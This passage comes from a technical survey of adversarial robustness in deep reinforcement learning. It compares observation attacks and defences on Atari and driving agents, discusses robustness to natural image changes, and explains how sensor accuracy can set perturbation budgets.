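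*TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that must keep a safety cost below a threshold. Here ε̄ grows at every step by a fraction of the last perturbation's size, so the attack can intensify. If each perturbation is limited to ε = 0.05, and ε̄ starts at 0.01 and grows by a tenth of each perturbation's size, then after 18 steps the coupling no longer restricts an attacker who always uses the full budget. In the best cases, Xu and colleagues report safety costs 190 times lower than with earlier methods and rewards 1.34 times higher. Their method's worst-case cost estimate considers every observation in the ball at each step, as WocaR does for reward, so that part of the defence does not use the coupling.

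### Small changes with a large meaning

The size of a change to an image can be a poor guide to its danger. Erasing a 20-pixel object by changing each pixel by 0.5 has an ℓ2 size of 2.2 and an ℓ∞ size of 0.5. Noise of 15/255 on every pixel of an 84 by 84 image has an ℓ2 size of 4.9 and an ℓ∞ size of 0.06. The erasure is smaller in ℓ2 and larger in ℓ∞, and only the erasure removes information that the agent needs. Raising the ℓ∞ budget to 0.5 would cover the erasure, but it would also let an attacker show a uniform grey screen at every step, and no policy could do well against that.

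The diffusion-guided attack by Sun and colleagues, which erased pedestrians from a driving agent's view, exploits this gap by generating frames that look ordinary but lead the agent to a harmful action. One version keeps each frame consistent with what really happened just before it, and the other continues the false sequence the agent has already seen. For the results in the table, the attacker altered every frame. Each cell gives the score for the first version, then the second.

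| Agent | Pong | Freeway | Driving simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DQN, no attack | 21 | 34.1 | 40.3 |
| DQN | −21 / −21 | 1.2 / 12.2 | 9.8 / 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | −21 / −20.8 | 19.4 / 19.4 | 5.4 / 3.7 |
| WocaR-DQN | −21 / −21 | 20.2 / 20.2 | 5.2 / 5.1 |
| CAR-DQN | −20.8 / −21 | 10.2 / 15.0 | 0.9 / 0.6 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6 / −21 | 21.8 / 10.6 | 18.8 / 4.8 |
| DMBP | −14.0 / −20.6 | 22.0 / 19.2 | 20.8 / 6.2 |

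No defence withstood the attacks in Pong or the driving simulator. An agent can earn the Freeway scores near 20 by moving forward blindly, so they don't show that a defence worked. In the driving simulator, the three agents with robust training scored lower under attack than plain DQN, though they may also have driven worse without an attack.

The denoisers did best against the first version of the new attack, but they can only restore a frame to something plausible, and the attack's frames are already plausible. On Freeway, DP-DQN scored 29.0 under PA-AD noise at 15/255 and 21.8 under the first version. The noisy frames scored 0.59 on a standard measure of image similarity, where 1 means identical, and the new attack's frames scored 0.999. Two detectors that compare successive frames flagged the noise but missed both versions of the new attack. A single trustworthy frame can expose the false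 sequence.

### Does robust training make natural changes more dangerous?

Images can also change without an attacker, for example when the light changes or a camera moves. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) tested Atari agents on brightness, blur, rotation and similar changes, and concluded that ordinary agents withstand them better than agents trained with the SA penalty or RADIAL. In the clearest example, brightness offsets from 3.1 to 20 made an adversarially trained agent's performance collapse but barely affected an ordinary agent. If these offsets are in grey levels, they exceed the usual training budget of 1/255, so no guarantee covered them, but it is still surprising that robust training made the agent worse.

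One explanation from Korkmaz is that adversarial noise is mostly fine detail, so training against it may leave an agent more exposed to broad changes such as a shift in brightness. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that adversarially trained agents still rely on fragile features, but in different parts of the screen than ordinary agents do.

The evidence is more mixed than the conclusion suggests. Korkmaz also compared the agents at fixed settings in BankHeist and Pong. These settings came from tests on ordinary agents, which lost at least 96% of their score in all 12 cases, so the other agents had little room to do worse. The SA agent did far better in one case, losing 0.3% of its score to blur in BankHeist, compared with 98% for the ordinary agent.

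Sun and colleagues later tried four of the changes on Pong and Freeway. SA-DQN scored higher than DQN in five of the eight cases, tied in one and scored lower in two. With altered brightness and contrast in Pong, DQN scored −21 and SA-DQN scored 11, but with a one-degree rotation in Freeway, DQN scored 26.6 and SA-DQN scored 21. The DMBP denoiser beat both agents in all eight cases. Robust training can therefore help or hurt when the changes fall outside its own perturbation set, so a designer has to test the changes that are likely to affect the camera's images.

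### Choosing a budget in practice

Chen and colleagues note that researchers often pick ε empirically. For a real system, a sensor's datasheet is a better starting point because it usually gives an accuracy for each quantity, which leads naturally to a vector budget. But the designer must check what the accuracy figure means. If it is the standard deviation σ of Gaussian noise, about 500 of the 11,000 readings in a 1,000-step Hopper episode would fall outside the 2σ limit that Everett and colleagues suggest. Keeping all 11,000 inside with 99% probability requires a limit of about 4.9σ, assuming independent errors.

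Measured error is better still, because it includes faults in mounting, wiring and software. A designer can run the robot beside an accurate reference instrument and record each sensor's largest error in each run. If conditions stay the same, the chance that a sensor's largest error in the next run exceeds its largest error in n earlier runs is at most 1/(n + 1), which is 1% after 99 runs. The recordings also show how fast errors change, which suggests a value for ε̄.

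Neither method limits a deliberate attacker, who may be able to replace a reading altogether. The budget then depends on which sensors the attacker can reach and which false readings the system would reject. Suppose a vehicle ignores any GPS position more than 2 metres from an estimate based on its wheels, and this estimate is accurate to 1 metre. An attacker who controls only the GPS can then move the accepted position by at most 3 metres from the true one. A rule that rejects sudden jumps can also justify ε̄. If the system rejects jumps of more than j and the true value moves by at most m per step, the perturbation can change by at most j + m per step.

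If nobody can state a budget, the designer can choose an acceptable loss and calculate the budget from it. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) does this for agents whose sensors produce each observation with a known probability. It looks for the largest change in those probabilities that keeps the loss of value below a chosen threshold. The adversary picks one change and cannot alter it later, so the model fits a worn sensor better than an attacker who reacts at every step.

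The single-coordinate test on Hopper supports a rough version of the same calculation. If a 10% loss is acceptable, the policy can tolerate a constant error of 0.1 in height, but not 0.2, and an error of 0.4 in the torso's angle. The designer can compare these figures with the sensors' accuracy and spend money on a better height sensor first.

A budget can also become too small over time. Suppose a sensor is accurate to 0.02 after calibration and drifts by up to 0.01 per hour. A budget of 0.05 covers this error for three hours, after which someone must recalibrate the sensor or assume a larger ε. Recalibration needs an independent reference, because an attacker who shifts a reading slowly can make the false value look normal.
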